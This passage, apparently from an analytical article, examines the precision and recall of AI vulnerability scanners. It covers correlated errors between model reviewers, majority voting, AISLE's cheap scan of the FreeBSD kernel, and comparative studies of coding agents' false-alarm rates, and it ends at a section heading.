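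If every baby with a high blood marker had gone straight to the sweat test, about 1.3% of referrals would have been real cases. The DNA test let through only 162 of the 1,415 false alarms (11%), which raised the share of real cases among referrals to 10%. The programme called in 180 families for a sweat test instead of more than 1,400.

Sinclair, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Performance of a Three-Tier (IRT-DNA-IRT) Cystic Fibrosis Screening Algorithm*, found that a similar programme in British Columbia had missed 6 of 76 cases among 401,977 babies. Two had no variant that the DNA test covered. The other four had too little of the protein in their blood at the first test to be sent for the DNA test, so a better DNA test would not have helped them. None of the four was close to the cut-off, so lowering it slightly would not have caught them either.

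### Two more stages for the million functions

In the earlier example, a tool examined a million functions, 100 of them flawed, and raised 90 true alarms and 49,995 false ones. We now add further stages that each pass 80% of the real flaws they receive and 10% of the false alarms. These rates are assumptions, and for now we also assume that the errors are independent.

| After stage | Real flaws left | False alarms left | Precision |
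|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 49,995 | 0.18% |
| 2 | 72 | about 5,000 | 1.4% |
| 3 | about 58 | about 500 | 10% |
| 4 | about 46 | about 50 | 48% |

Likelihood ratios multiply as well. The first stage has a ratio of 18 and each later stage a ratio of 8, so an alarm that survives all three stages multiplies the odds of a flaw by 18 × 8 × 8, or 1,152. One in ten of the surviving alarms is real, compared with one in 556 after the first stage. But the cascade misses 42 of the 100 flaws, including 32 that the first stage caught.

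None of these stages is impressive alone, but adding a fourth brings the precision close to half. In theory, then, Fort is right that a system can filter out a weak model's errors.

### When the stages share mistakes

The calculated result assumes that the tests' errors are independent, which is not true even in Queensland. About one newborn in 35 carries a single faulty copy of the cystic fibrosis gene, which does not cause the disease. If carriers were no more likely than other babies to have a high blood marker, about 41 of the 1,433 babies sent for DNA testing would have been carriers. The laboratory found 139 with a single variant, even though its test covers only the common variants. Carrying one faulty copy apparently raises the blood marker too, so the same harmless condition can trigger both tests.

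Sound code that looks dangerous could affect a chain of code checks in the same way. Suppose that a fifth of the first-stage false alarms, 9,999 of them, pass every later stage. The other 39,996 are removed at the usual rate, leaving about 400 after the third stage. About 10,400 false alarms then remain with the 58 real flaws, so the precision is about 0.6% instead of 10%. A fourth stage would lower the precision slightly, because it would remove 12 of the 58 flaws but only a small share of the false alarms.

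That example makes the later stages less accurate as well as less independent, since the second stage now passes 28% of the false alarms it receives instead of 10%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that separates the two effects. If one check wrongly accepts a share *p* of false items and another a share *q*, the share that both accept is:

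> *pq* + *ρ* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

Here *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. If *p* and *q* are equal, a correlation of 1 means the two checks make the same errors. The table applies the formula to the second and third stages, each of which still passes 10% of the first-stage false alarms, and keeps the number of surviving flaws at 58.

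| Correlation between the two stages' errors | False alarms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 1,600 | 3.4% |
| 0.5 | 2,700 | 2.1% |
| 1 | 5,000 | 1.1% |

Measuring each stage separately would give the same error rates in every row. Only a test of the whole chain, or of both stages on the same alarms, would show the difference.

Dependence can also let more real flaws through. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that if two tests tend to agree about sick people, the second is more sensitive among those who tested positive on the first. If the second and third stages also agreed on every real flaw, 72 flaws would survive instead of 58. With a correlation of 1 for the false alarms, precision would rise only from 1.1% to 1.4%.

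Software engineers ran into the same problem in the 1980s. They hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs, which works best if the versions fail independently. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programmers wrote the same program separately, and their versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. On a million test inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected under independence.

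Majority voting among three programs still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems. Voting among three or five programs achieved about 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and less than 30% when the same model had written all the programs. Correlated checks can therefore be useful, but multiplying their error rates overstates their benefit.

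### Another opinion from a model

The simplest later stage uses a language model to judge whether the alarm is right. If the same model raised the alarm, the cause of any mistake is probably still present, because the training, parameters and code are the same. In AISLE's tests on the repaired FreeBSD function, models often wrongly reported that a negative length could get past the new check. A reviewing model that makes the same mistake will approve that alarm.

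Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Verification Mirage*, using six small models that answer questions about medical images. When the models judged their own answers in a fresh session, they accepted 71% of the wrong ones. Jin and colleagues also had every model judge the others' wrong answers. After they allowed for lenient judges and unusually convincing errors, the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own. Hiding the first answer and asking the model to solve the problem again did not help much, because it repeated the error or gave a compatible one in 79% of cases. The percentages may be quite different for code, but the explanation is not specific to images.

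A different model is a better reviewer in this respect, though perhaps not by much. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more, as did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may be because one wrong option was more tempting than the others, and the 60% figure doesn't measure how often both models are wrong.

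Gorbett and colleagues measured how often two models both accept the same false statement, which is closer to a shared false alarm. Across 15 open-weight models, the correlation between errors in the models' answers was about 0.25, as in the second row of the table. They also trained simple classifiers to extract a true-or-false verdict from each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. The models' individual error rates mattered at least as much as their similarity, so an accurate reviewer from the same family can be a better choice than an inaccurate one from another.

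Adding more reviewers quickly stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

> 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and people disagree about many of the items, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) provides a clearer case, in which a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model scored 90.5%.

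Knowing the correlation between every pair of checks is not enough to predict how a longer chain will perform. Suppose that checks A and B each pass a false alarm half the time, at random, and that check C passes it exactly when A and B agree. Every pair of checks is independent, but all three pass the false alarm 25% of the time, not 12.5%. Chen (2026) found a gap of about this size in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*. All 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% that a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted.

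*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) reports a result that looks more encouraging. Five models searched computer records for signs of an attack and raised 37 different false alarms, of which one came from two models and the rest from one model each. But a search can go wrong in many places, whereas a reviewer in a cascade is given one particular alarm, often with an argument for it, and has to accept or reject it. A model that would never have raised the alarm itself may still accept it.

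*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) is closer to that situation, because its models checked whether other systems' work met set requirements. The errors of three leading models overlapped by 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. Even independent errors would overlap somewhat, by an amount that depends on how often each model errs. If overlap means the share of two models' combined errors that both make, two independent judges that are each wrong 20% of the time would overlap by 11%. The result suggests that strong models differ usefully as reviewers, but not that their errors are independent.

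Requiring several models to agree also lowers sensitivity. *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that it reduced false alarms on repaired code but increased the number of real flaws missed. The models reached no consensus on one flaw that took specialist knowledge of file systems to recognise, so the vote discarded the few correct detections.

Reviewers can instead be combined to catch more errors, by keeping everything either one reports, though this also keeps both reviewers' false alarms. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code and documents. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of them, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. The second model may simply have been better at the task, since two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair.

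### A vote over repeated runs

Another common check is to ask the same model the same question many times and take the majority answer. This removes errors that appear in only some runs, but not errors the model makes nearly every time.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that a model wrongly approves each false alarm in one group, 80% of the total, in one run out of five, and each of the remaining 20% in nine runs out of ten. A single run approves 34% of the false alarms. A majority vote over nine runs approves 2% of the first group and 99.9% of the second, or about 22% overall. Even a thousand runs would not bring the figure below 20%. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) proves more generally that voting suppresses random variation exponentially fast but is "blind to systematic bias".

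On hard questions, models often give the same wrong answer run after run. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on graduate-level science. When at least 80% of the answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and the questions were chosen to be difficult. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that majority voting lowered small models' accuracy on most hard science problems, because the most likely answer was wrong and more runs made it more likely to win the vote.

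Newer models usually reason at length before answering. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two models with their reasoning switched on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to be identical with reasoning on. On one mathematics test, the probability of a match rose from 30% to 49% for the larger model. The models were also wrong much less often, so the overall benefit of voting stayed about the same. A reasoning model may therefore raise fewer false alarms, but repeating the check will be worse at exposing those that remain.

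### A test in the world

The third kind of check runs the program. To test a report that a certain input will crash the program, someone can run it on that input. Whether it crashes does not depend on how convincing a model finds the report, so this check can remove even false alarms that fool every model in the chain. Anthropic's automatic memory check on FFmpeg was a test of this kind.

The test still has to check the right thing. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes AI agents whose programs passed the agents' own checks and then failed independent ones. An agent that misunderstands a task can build the same misunderstanding into its test. A model looking for vulnerabilities might crash a function by calling it directly with an input that the rest of the program would never let through, in which case the crash would not reveal a vulnerability.

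A failure that shows up when code runs is much stronger evidence of an error than a clean result is of correctness. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten AI agents that checked their own work on computing tasks. When a check indicated an error, there really was one about 93% of the time, but many wrong solutions passed the checks.

For the same reason, a failed attempt to reproduce a flaw does not show that the code is sound. Some flaws appear only with rare timing or particular hardware. Others, like the one that made Botan trust a forged certificate, never cause a crash. The person or model attempting the reproduction may also lack the skill to trigger a real flaw.

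Assume that a reproduction step is added to the three-stage cascade in which a fifth of the false alarms get past every model, and that it succeeds for half of the real flaws and one false alarm in 1,000. The 58 flaws and 10,400 false alarms become 29 flaws and about 10 false alarms. Precision rises from 0.6% to about 73%, which no number of further checks by similar models could have achieved. But the list now misses 71 of the original 100 flaws, including 29 that are among the alarms nobody could reproduce. About 0.3% of those alarms are real, roughly half the rate before the attempt.

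Shared mistakes also increase the work that reaches this last stage. If the first three stages made independent errors, they would leave about 560 alarms to reproduce. With a fifth of the false alarms passing every stage, they leave nearly 10,500, which include the same 58 flaws.

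## What did a cheap scan of a whole operating-system kernel produce?

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with one another, so a flaw in it can expose the whole machine. In April 2026 AISLE ran a very small commercial model over nearly the whole FreeBSD kernel and reported finding real bugs. This is the strongest public evidence that weak models can discover flaws, because nobody had selected the flawed code for the model or knew in advance what the flaws were.

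### From 35,000 files to three bugs

Fort used the scanner from AISLE's second test on the repaired FreeBSD function. It is deliberately simple, and can search the rest of the code for a name but can't run anything. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano did every step, from describing each file to reviewing its own alarms. It was the smallest model OpenAI offered and cost $0.20 per million input tokens. It was so bad at following a format that Fort had to write a lot of software to read its answers.

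The kernel directory contained about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines. Fort left out file types unlikely to contain code and limited file size, so the scan may have been unable to find flaws in the largest files. It focused on memory errors and took ten hours.

| Stage | What was left | Who or what did the work |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel directory | about 35,000 files | |
| First alarms | number not published | GPT-5.4-nano |
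| Alarms after automatic triage | "hundreds" | GPT-5.4-nano |
| Alarms reviewed in depth | the top 30 to 40 | coding assistants and people |
| Real bugs | "a number" | coding assistants and people |
| Bugs described individually | 3 | |

Coding assistants are AI tools for programmers, and they usually run on much stronger models than GPT-5.4-nano. Fort did not say which assistants AISLE used. The small model did the scanning, detection and triage, but not the verification. Fort acknowledged that the model made many mistakes in triage, keeping false alarms and throwing out real bugs.

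Fort put the weekend's model bill at under $100, including a scan of the OpenBSD kernel and all the tests on known flaws. That is plausible, since reading the FreeBSD kernel twice would cost about $30, assuming ten tokens per line. But the items Fort lists do not include the coding assistants or anybody's working time. Fort also called the model about 100 times cheaper than Mythos. That figure compares prices per token, not the cost of finding a flaw, and it relies on a guess at the price of Mythos.

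### What FreeBSD's developers confirmed

Two of the three bugs are in the part of the kernel that checks requests to NFS, a system for sharing files over a network. Fort lists both as confirmed. Rick Macklem (2026), who maintains FreeBSD's NFS code, replied to Fort on a public mailing list within hours and agreed to commit a fix for one of them. Macklem thought the worst that bug could do was make the server mistake valid requests for repeats, so although the bug was real, it was probably not a vulnerability.

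Developers had fixed the same bug in another copy of the code in 2017, after an older automatic checker called Coverity found it, but nobody had carried the fix over to the kernel. The bug still counts as a new find in the kernel, though an easier one than a mistake nobody had seen anywhere.

The other NFS bug could make the kernel write outside an array if two operations occurred with unlucky timing. Fort told Macklem that an attacker would need authenticated access as well as the right timing, which limited the practical impact. Macklem thought the bug was unlikely to cause serious trouble and promised to look at it later.

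Both bugs are in the same file as the FreeBSD flaw that Mythos found, which AISLE had also used to test the scanner. The scanner gave the model the same general instructions for every file, so the shared location doesn't mean that anyone steered the model there. Still, reviewers who had spent days on that file may have found it easier to tell which alarms in it were real.

Fort describes the third bug, which AISLE calls AISLE-2026-8073, as a memory error that had been in the kernel's networking code for about 26 years. AISLE reproduced the error by running the code under an automatic memory check. Whether anyone could exploit it seemed to depend on how the machine was configured. FreeBSD's security team acknowledged the report and was still investigating when Fort's post appeared. By June, AISLE's public tally for FreeBSD was three vulnerabilities, not including this one.

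AISLE also reported several possible bugs to OpenBSD, without giving details.

The scan of the whole codebase found previously unknown bugs, one of which may be serious. It is less clear whether any of them is a confirmed *vulnerability*.

### Did the small model flag everything?

Before the scan, critics reasonably worried that a small model would raise more alarms than its users could handle. One commenter on the forum Hacker News, johnfn, predicted that a small model run on 10,000 files would report 9,500 vulnerabilities, but later called the number a conjecture. At that rate, the FreeBSD scan would have produced about 33,000 reports.

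The scan produced hundreds of alarms. Even if there were 999, each in a different file, the scanner flagged fewer than 3% of the kernel's files. The prediction was wrong about the scanner's final output, and the scanner used the same small model to raise alarms and to discard them.

The prediction may have been right about the first stage, though. The blogger clearbluejar ran AISLE's scanner with two other small models on about 50 files from the same kernel.

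| | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-OSS-20b |
|---|---|---|
| First alarms | 157 | 173 |
| Alarms after automatic triage | 30 | 21 |

Both models initially raised more than three alarms per file. If GPT-5.4-nano behaved similarly, it raised roughly 100,000 alarms across the kernel and then rejected nearly all of them.

clearbluejar's test also left surprisingly many alarms after triage. The 50 files have about 20,000 lines. Scaled up to 7.5 million lines, the 30 and 21 alarms become about 11,000 and 8,000, at least eight times Fort's "hundreds". GPT-5.4-nano may be stricter than the other two models. The 50 files also handle network requests, so they probably look more dangerous than the average kernel file. Either way, somebody who runs the same scanner with a different small model shouldn't count on only hundreds of alarms.

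clearbluejar read all 30 of Gemma's remaining alarms and found that exactly one was a real defect. It was a deadlock, where parts of a program wait for each other forever, and had nothing to do with the flaw that clearbluejar was looking for. One in 30 is a precision of about 3%, but with so few alarms it is compatible with anything from about 0.1% to 17%.

### What the published numbers leave open

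Fort's figures imply that the scanner wrongly flagged at most about 3% of files after triage, since that would be the rate if every alarm were false. That is far below the 67% of runs in which small models, called directly, had flagged the repaired FreeBSD function. Triage and the easier mix of files both help explain the difference.

But we can't calculate precision or sensitivity, because Fort didn't say how many of the surviving alarms were real and nobody knows how many flaws the kernel contains. The table uses only assumed numbers to show two scenarios that both fit what Fort published.

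| | Few flaws, many caught | Many flaws, few caught |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the kernel | 50 | 1,000 |
| Alarms after triage | 500 | 500 |
| Real flaws among those alarms | 25 | 5 |
| Precision | 5% | 1% |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 0.5% |

The scanner in the middle column would be very useful to a defender. The one in the right column would still be worth paying $100 for, but it would leave 995 flaws in place.

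If all three described bugs were real and came from the 40 or fewer alarms that AISLE reviewed, at least 7.5% of those alarms were real. The actual share could be much higher, because Fort didn't give the total number of real bugs. We can infer little from this about the hundreds of alarms that the scanner ranked lower, which could contain anywhere from a few real bugs to dozens, depending on how well the ranking worked.

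The review had no comparison group either. If 1,000 of the 35,000 files contained a real bug of some kind, 35 files picked at random would include one such file on average, and a strong coding assistant might find the bug without help from GPT-5.4-nano. A fair test would give the same reviewers random files mixed in with the flagged ones.

The small models did find at least one of the bugs, AISLE-2026-8073, themselves. Fort later gave the file to six models, and they detected the bug in 17 of 19 runs. GPT-5.4-nano detected it in two of three. Those rates probably overstate how reliably the models detect bugs, since AISLE chose this one because GPT-5.4-nano had already found it. But they show that the original alarm was not a lucky guess that a stronger assistant turned into a finding.

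Other people have since reported kernel flaws that could help measure what the scan missed. At the end of April, FreeBSD disclosed one in its packet filter and another in the mechanism that starts programs. Calif's *An AI audit of FreeBSD* reports 15 kernel bugs that the company's experts found with AI, including three that let an attacker run code remotely. AISLE could check how many of these flaws were in the code that weekend and how many its scanner flagged, including in the hundreds of alarms that nobody reviewed. This would give a rough estimate of the scanner's sensitivity on flaws that AISLE didn't choose. Outsiders can't do this because Fort's post didn't list the alarms.

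### Checks on flaws that AISLE already knew

Before scanning the kernel, Fort tested the scanner on known flaws. GPT-5.4-nano detected the FreeBSD flaw from Mythos in two of three runs, which is compatible with a true detection rate from 9% to 99%. It raised no false alarms about that flaw in three runs on the repaired file, but Fort did not count alarms about anything else.

The scanner did less well on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. AISLE had discovered 15 vulnerabilities there in the second half of 2025, and the cheap scanner reliably detected only "a handful" of them. Fort reported detailed results for the one the models detected most reliably, which GPT-5.4-nano still found in only one of three runs. Some of the 15 were missed by every model. Fort accepted that the scanner would probably miss many of AISLE's more complex finds, especially errors in a program's logic.

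These tests used single files that contained a flaw. Fort argued that scanning a whole directory would give the same result, because the scanner examines each file separately. The scanner does work that way, but a scan that reads each file once has only one chance to detect each flaw. Both of clearbluejar's scans of 50 files missed the Mythos flaw at the first attempt. GPT-OSS-20b raised an alarm about it, but triage discarded the alarm. When clearbluejar repeated the triage, the alarm survived 11 times out of 14.

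If GPT-5.4-nano really catches two thirds of flaws like the one Mythos found, a single scan of the kernel will miss the other third. It will miss most of the harder flaws, like those in OpenSSL.

### AISLE's claim to match Mythos

By June, AISLE was making a much bigger claim. Fort, in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, wrote that the company matched Mythos at finding zero-days, though not at writing exploits. Fort relied on public credits from the maintainers of three projects:

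- **FreeBSD:** three vulnerabilities each for AISLE and Anthropic.
- **OpenSSL:** 20 of the 23 vulnerabilities disclosed in three releases went to AISLE. In the latest of them, AISLE had five and Anthropic one, which AISLE had reported 63 days earlier.
- **curl:** at least five for AISLE. Mythos had reported five "confirmed" flaws, of which only one was a vulnerability.

*The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) gives the same account of the Mythos scan of curl, based on what curl's lead developer wrote. AISLE counted more than 200 published vulnerabilities in total.

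Maintainers accepted these flaws as real and new, and AISLE had no answer key, which is an important advantage over any benchmark. The flaws are good evidence that AISLE's commercial system discovers vulnerabilities, but it is harder to tell whether weak models found them.

The cheap scan did not find AISLE's three FreeBSD vulnerabilities. AISLE attributes them to its "multi-model system", which found them on 13 April, just after the weekend of the scan. AISLE says the system used "far cheaper models" than Mythos, but doesn't name them. Fort's *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days* reports that two of the vulnerabilities were in the program that obtains a computer's network address and the third was in a library for passing data between programs. The address program runs outside the kernel.

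The OpenSSL record supports the same conclusion. If the cheap scanner reliably detects only a handful of AISLE's first 15 OpenSSL flaws, AISLE must have found the rest some other way, perhaps with stronger models, better software around the models, more human work, or all of these. Fort says that AISLE relies on widely available models and can even run on downloadable ones. But "widely available" also describes flagship models like Opus 4.6, which anyone could pay to use. Fort's April post recommended such models for cases where small ones fall short.

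### How much of the work did people do?

AISLE's two accounts of how the FreeBSD vulnerabilities were found are compatible but differ in emphasis. Fort wrote that a security researcher, Joshua Rogers, discovered them using AISLE's AI system. AISLE wrote that its "autonomous analyzer" found them, after which its researchers verified their impact and Rogers built a demonstration and wrote the reports. FreeBSD's advisories credit Rogers and the AISLE research team. It's hard to tell from AISLE's accounts how long Rogers spent on each flaw.

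AISLE's *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works* suggests asking whether a system handles the full process or humans are "still doing the hard parts". Some researchers give a rough answer. Garrity quotes Naveen Sunkavally, who used Claude to find a flaw in the message-handling program ActiveMQ and described the work as "80% Claude with 20% gift-wrapping by a human". AISLE has given no such split for its 200 vulnerabilities.

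Anthropic's totals also involve people and surrounding software, so the comparison is fair to Anthropic in that respect. But it is unfair in relying on published flaws, which are a poor measure of how many a model has found when there is a large backlog. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reported that only 126 of Project Glasswing's roughly 23,000 findings had become published CVEs, though many of the rest may be false alarms or duplicates. AISLE also has a backlog, with more than ten further FreeBSD findings awaiting disclosure or repair.

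### The Berkeley tracker

Fort's June post also cites a public tracker run by the Vulnerability Initiative at the University of California, Berkeley. The tracker counts published vulnerabilities attributed to AI agents and ranks the organisations behind them in eight categories. By Fort's account, AISLE came first in three: the total number of vulnerabilities, the variety of types, and coverage of the most dangerous types. Anthropic and Google each came first in one.

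VulnCheck, a company that monitors attacks, drew partly on data from Berkeley's tracker for its report *State of Exploitation 1H 2026*. The report counted 1,061 vulnerabilities attributed to AI-assisted discovery, of which attackers had exploited 14.

Ranking first for total vulnerabilities shows that AISLE's system works and that AISLE has used it a lot. It doesn't measure how many flaws the system finds per hour or per dollar, and a company can raise its total by choosing software that few people have searched. AISLE's total includes 38 vulnerabilities in OpenEMR, a medical records program, compared with three in FreeBSD. Published CVEs also leave out false alarms, so the ranking doesn't show how many alarms AISLE's reviewers had to check for each real flaw.

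## How often are alarms wrong when tools scan real projects?

To count false alarms, somebody has to run a scanner on real projects and judge its reports. A research group in China did this for eleven tools in 2026, and the maintainers of two open-source projects have published their verdicts on reports from Anthropic's models.

### Eleven tools on 24 live projects

In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested four traditional analysers, which apply hand-written rules without a language model, and five research tools, which use a language model within a fixed procedure. They also tested two general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, which search files, run commands and choose their own next steps.

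The tools first looked for 265 known flaws, 110 in C or C++ and 155 in Java, and the share they found was their recall. They then scanned current versions of 24 live projects or parts of projects, which ranged from 1,700 to six million lines. They searched each one for a single kind of flaw, such as memory that a program never releases.

For the live projects, Li and colleagues took up to 300 warnings per tool and project, 6,442 in all, and had Codex label each one as real or false. People checked 621 of the labels and agreed with 94.4% of them. Weighting these results to match the whole sample gave an estimated accuracy of 98.2% for Codex's labels.

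That accuracy is less reassuring than it sounds, because Codex labelled 5,896 of the warnings false, and calling every warning false would have matched 91.5% of its labels. An error rate of 1.8% also means about 119 wrong labels, when only 546 warnings were labelled "real". Errors on that scale would not change a false discovery rate of 95% much, but the number of real flaws could be off by a fifth.

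Codex also judged its own warnings, which is a concern because models readily accept their own mistakes. But human checkers reviewed up to five "real" and five "false" labels for each tool on each project. Codex's warnings never had more than five of either label on a project, so people presumably checked all 44.

| Tool | False discovery rate, C/C++ | False discovery rate, Java | Known flaws found, C/C++ | Known flaws found, Java |
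|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 9% | 32% | 60% | 64% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 82% | 59% | 82% |
| CodeQL (traditional) | 86% | 77% | 14% | 14% |
| Semgrep's rules (traditional) | 100% | 93% | 0% | 7% |

Codex raised only 22 warnings in C and C++, 2 of them false, and 22 in Java, 7 of them false. The 95% confidence intervals for its false-alarm rates are therefore wide, at 1% to 29% for C and C++ and 14% to 55% for Java. The gap between the agents is still too large to be due to chance, since 35 of Codex's 44 warnings were real, compared with 28 of Claude Code's 131. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code often reported suspicious code before it had fully checked how data could reach it. Codex took about 32 actions per warning, such as searches and file reads, and Claude Code took about 21.

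The recall figures may be too high for both agents, because the known flaws came from three published datasets and the models could have seen some of them in training.

### The same tool on different code

The share of warnings that were real varied widely between projects. In gpac, a multimedia program, 11 of Claude Code's 15 warnings were real. In six of the Java projects, where the tools searched for ways to inject commands or code, all 25 of Claude Code's warnings and all three of Codex's were false. All the tools together raised 667 warnings on those six projects, and Codex labelled two of them real.

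Prevalence probably explains much of this, since some projects may contain almost no flaws of the kind a tool looks for. The kinds of flaw also differed, and injection may be harder to judge. Either way, an average over 24 projects is a poor guide to the next one.

### Why the warnings were wrong

Li and colleagues sorted the 5,896 false alarms by cause, again using Codex for most of the labelling. In 63% of cases, the tool had mistaken harmless code for security-relevant code. One research tool, IRIS running GPT-4, made 44% of those mistakes, so the 63% figure mostly reflects a few tools that raise many false alarms.

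Another 15% came from not following the code far enough. For example, Claude Code reported a memory leak in the Linux kernel because a function could stop early without releasing some memory, but the function that called it released that memory. In a further 9%, the tool overlooked a check or clean-up step that made the code safe. Larger models made this mistake in ordinary code, as small models had on the repaired FreeBSD function.

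Many false alarms also share a single cause. CodeQL raised 6,345 warnings on gpac, and 4,827 of them arose because the project's programmers omit a check that their conventions make unnecessary. Someone who knows the convention can dismiss all of these at once.

The agents' misses also came largely from unfamiliarity with the project. When Li and colleagues told the agents which of a project's own functions reserve and release memory, Codex found 90% of 50 memory leaks, up from 68%, and Claude Code found 96%, up from 80%.

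### A stronger model in the same tool

The five research tools originally used older models. Li and colleagues replaced these with GPT-5.4 and ran everything again.

| Tool | Older model | False discovery rate, older model | False discovery rate, GPT-5.4 | Known flaws found, older model → GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | GPT-4 | 98% | 79% | 43 → 33 of 105 |
| INFERROI | GPT-4 | 96% | 96% | 31 → 33 of 50 |
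| LLMDFA | GPT-4 | 100% | 100% | 0 → 1 of 39 |
| RepoAudit | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 93% | 95% | 0 → 2 of 110 |
| KNighter | o3-mini | 81% | 96% | 0 → 0 of 110 |

Only IRIS clearly improved. Its warnings on the live projects fell from 2,789 to 268, though it found fewer of the known flaws. KNighter got worse, raising 270 warnings instead of 48.

RepoAudit and Codex ran the same GPT-5.4 on the same C and C++ code. RepoAudit found 2 of the 110 known flaws, and 95% of its warnings on live projects were false. Codex found 66, and 9% of its warnings were false. This is good evidence for Fort's claim that the system around a model matters. But it gives some reason to doubt that an elaborate system can make up for a weak model, because the best-performing system imposed the least structure and left most decisions to a strong model. The study did not include a small current model running inside Codex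 or Claude Code, so it can't show how much of their performance they would keep with one.

### Examining every function or letting the agent choose

Codex achieved its low false discovery rate while reading only part of the code, which it chose itself. The 24 projects contain about 25 million lines, or about 250 million tokens if we assume ten tokens per line. Codex read about 47 million tokens, including anything it read twice, so it saw at most about a fifth of the code. Nobody knows how many flaws were in the rest.

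*Antaeus* tests that choice directly on 35 C and C++ projects, each with one known logic flaw, such as a missing check on who may change a setting. Such flaws rarely cause crashes, and the code around them often looks normal.

The Antaeus system first uses a keyword filter and a language model's ranking to cut about 187,000 functions to a shortlist of about 6,100, counting its two searches of each project separately. The shortlist kept all 35 functions known to be flawed and about 3.3% of functions overall, which gives it a likelihood ratio of about 30 as a screening test. A model then examines each function on the shortlist, along with the code that function calls and a summary of what the project is meant to protect.

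The study compared this with a model that reads each shortlisted function on its own, and with agents that choose what to read in the project. Each method ran three times. *Antaeus* counts a flaw as found if any of the three runs caught it, but reports false alarms as an average per run. The table adds the average number of flaws found per run so that it can be compared fairly with the false alarms.

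| Method | Flaws found in any of 3 runs | Flaws found per run | False alarms per run | False alarms per flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antaeus, Opus 4.7 | 20 | 17.3 | 1,732 | 100 |
| Each function alone, Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7.3 | 2,009 | 274 |
| Agent, Opus 4.7 | 5 | 2.3 | 410 | 176 |
| Agent given the shortlist, Opus 4.7 | 13 | 6.3 | 1,060 | 167 |
| Agent, Opus 4.8 | 7 | 4.0 | 240 | 60 |
| Agent given the shortlist, Opus 4.8 | 9 | 3.7 | 598 | 163 |
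| Antaeus, GPT-5.4 | 14 | 12.7 | 3,606 | 285 |

*Antaeus* reports its own yield with Opus 4.7 as one confirmed flaw per 87 alarms. A fairer figure is about one per 100, because finding all 20 flaws would mean checking the alarms from three runs.

The Opus 4.8 agent raised the fewest false alarms per flaw, but it found less than a quarter as many flaws per run as Antaeus. When given the shortlist, it raised more than twice as many false alarms and found no more flaws per run, because it still didn't examine everything on the list. The Opus 4.7 agent's figures may be too low, because in 28 of the 35 projects at least one of its three runs raised no false alarms, which looks like a failed run.

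Letting the agent choose also made the results less repeatable. When Antaeus with Opus 4.7 found a flaw in at least one run, it found that flaw in 87% of runs on average, compared with 57% for the Opus 4.8 agent. A short list from a single run therefore includes only some of the flaws that the same agent would report in other runs.

The system's last filter drops a concern if the model raises it about many similar operations, on the assumption that this is how the project works. With Opus 4.7, the filter removed 25% of the false alarms and none of the known flaws.

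These false discovery rates, around 98% or more, are much higher than those of the agents in Li and colleagues' study, but the two studies count false alarms differently. *Antaeus* treats every report except the one known flaw as false, even if it identifies another real flaw. The kind of flaw also matters. Codex with GPT-5.4, the most precise tool in Li and colleagues' test, found none of the 35.

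### What Anthropic's 90.6% covers

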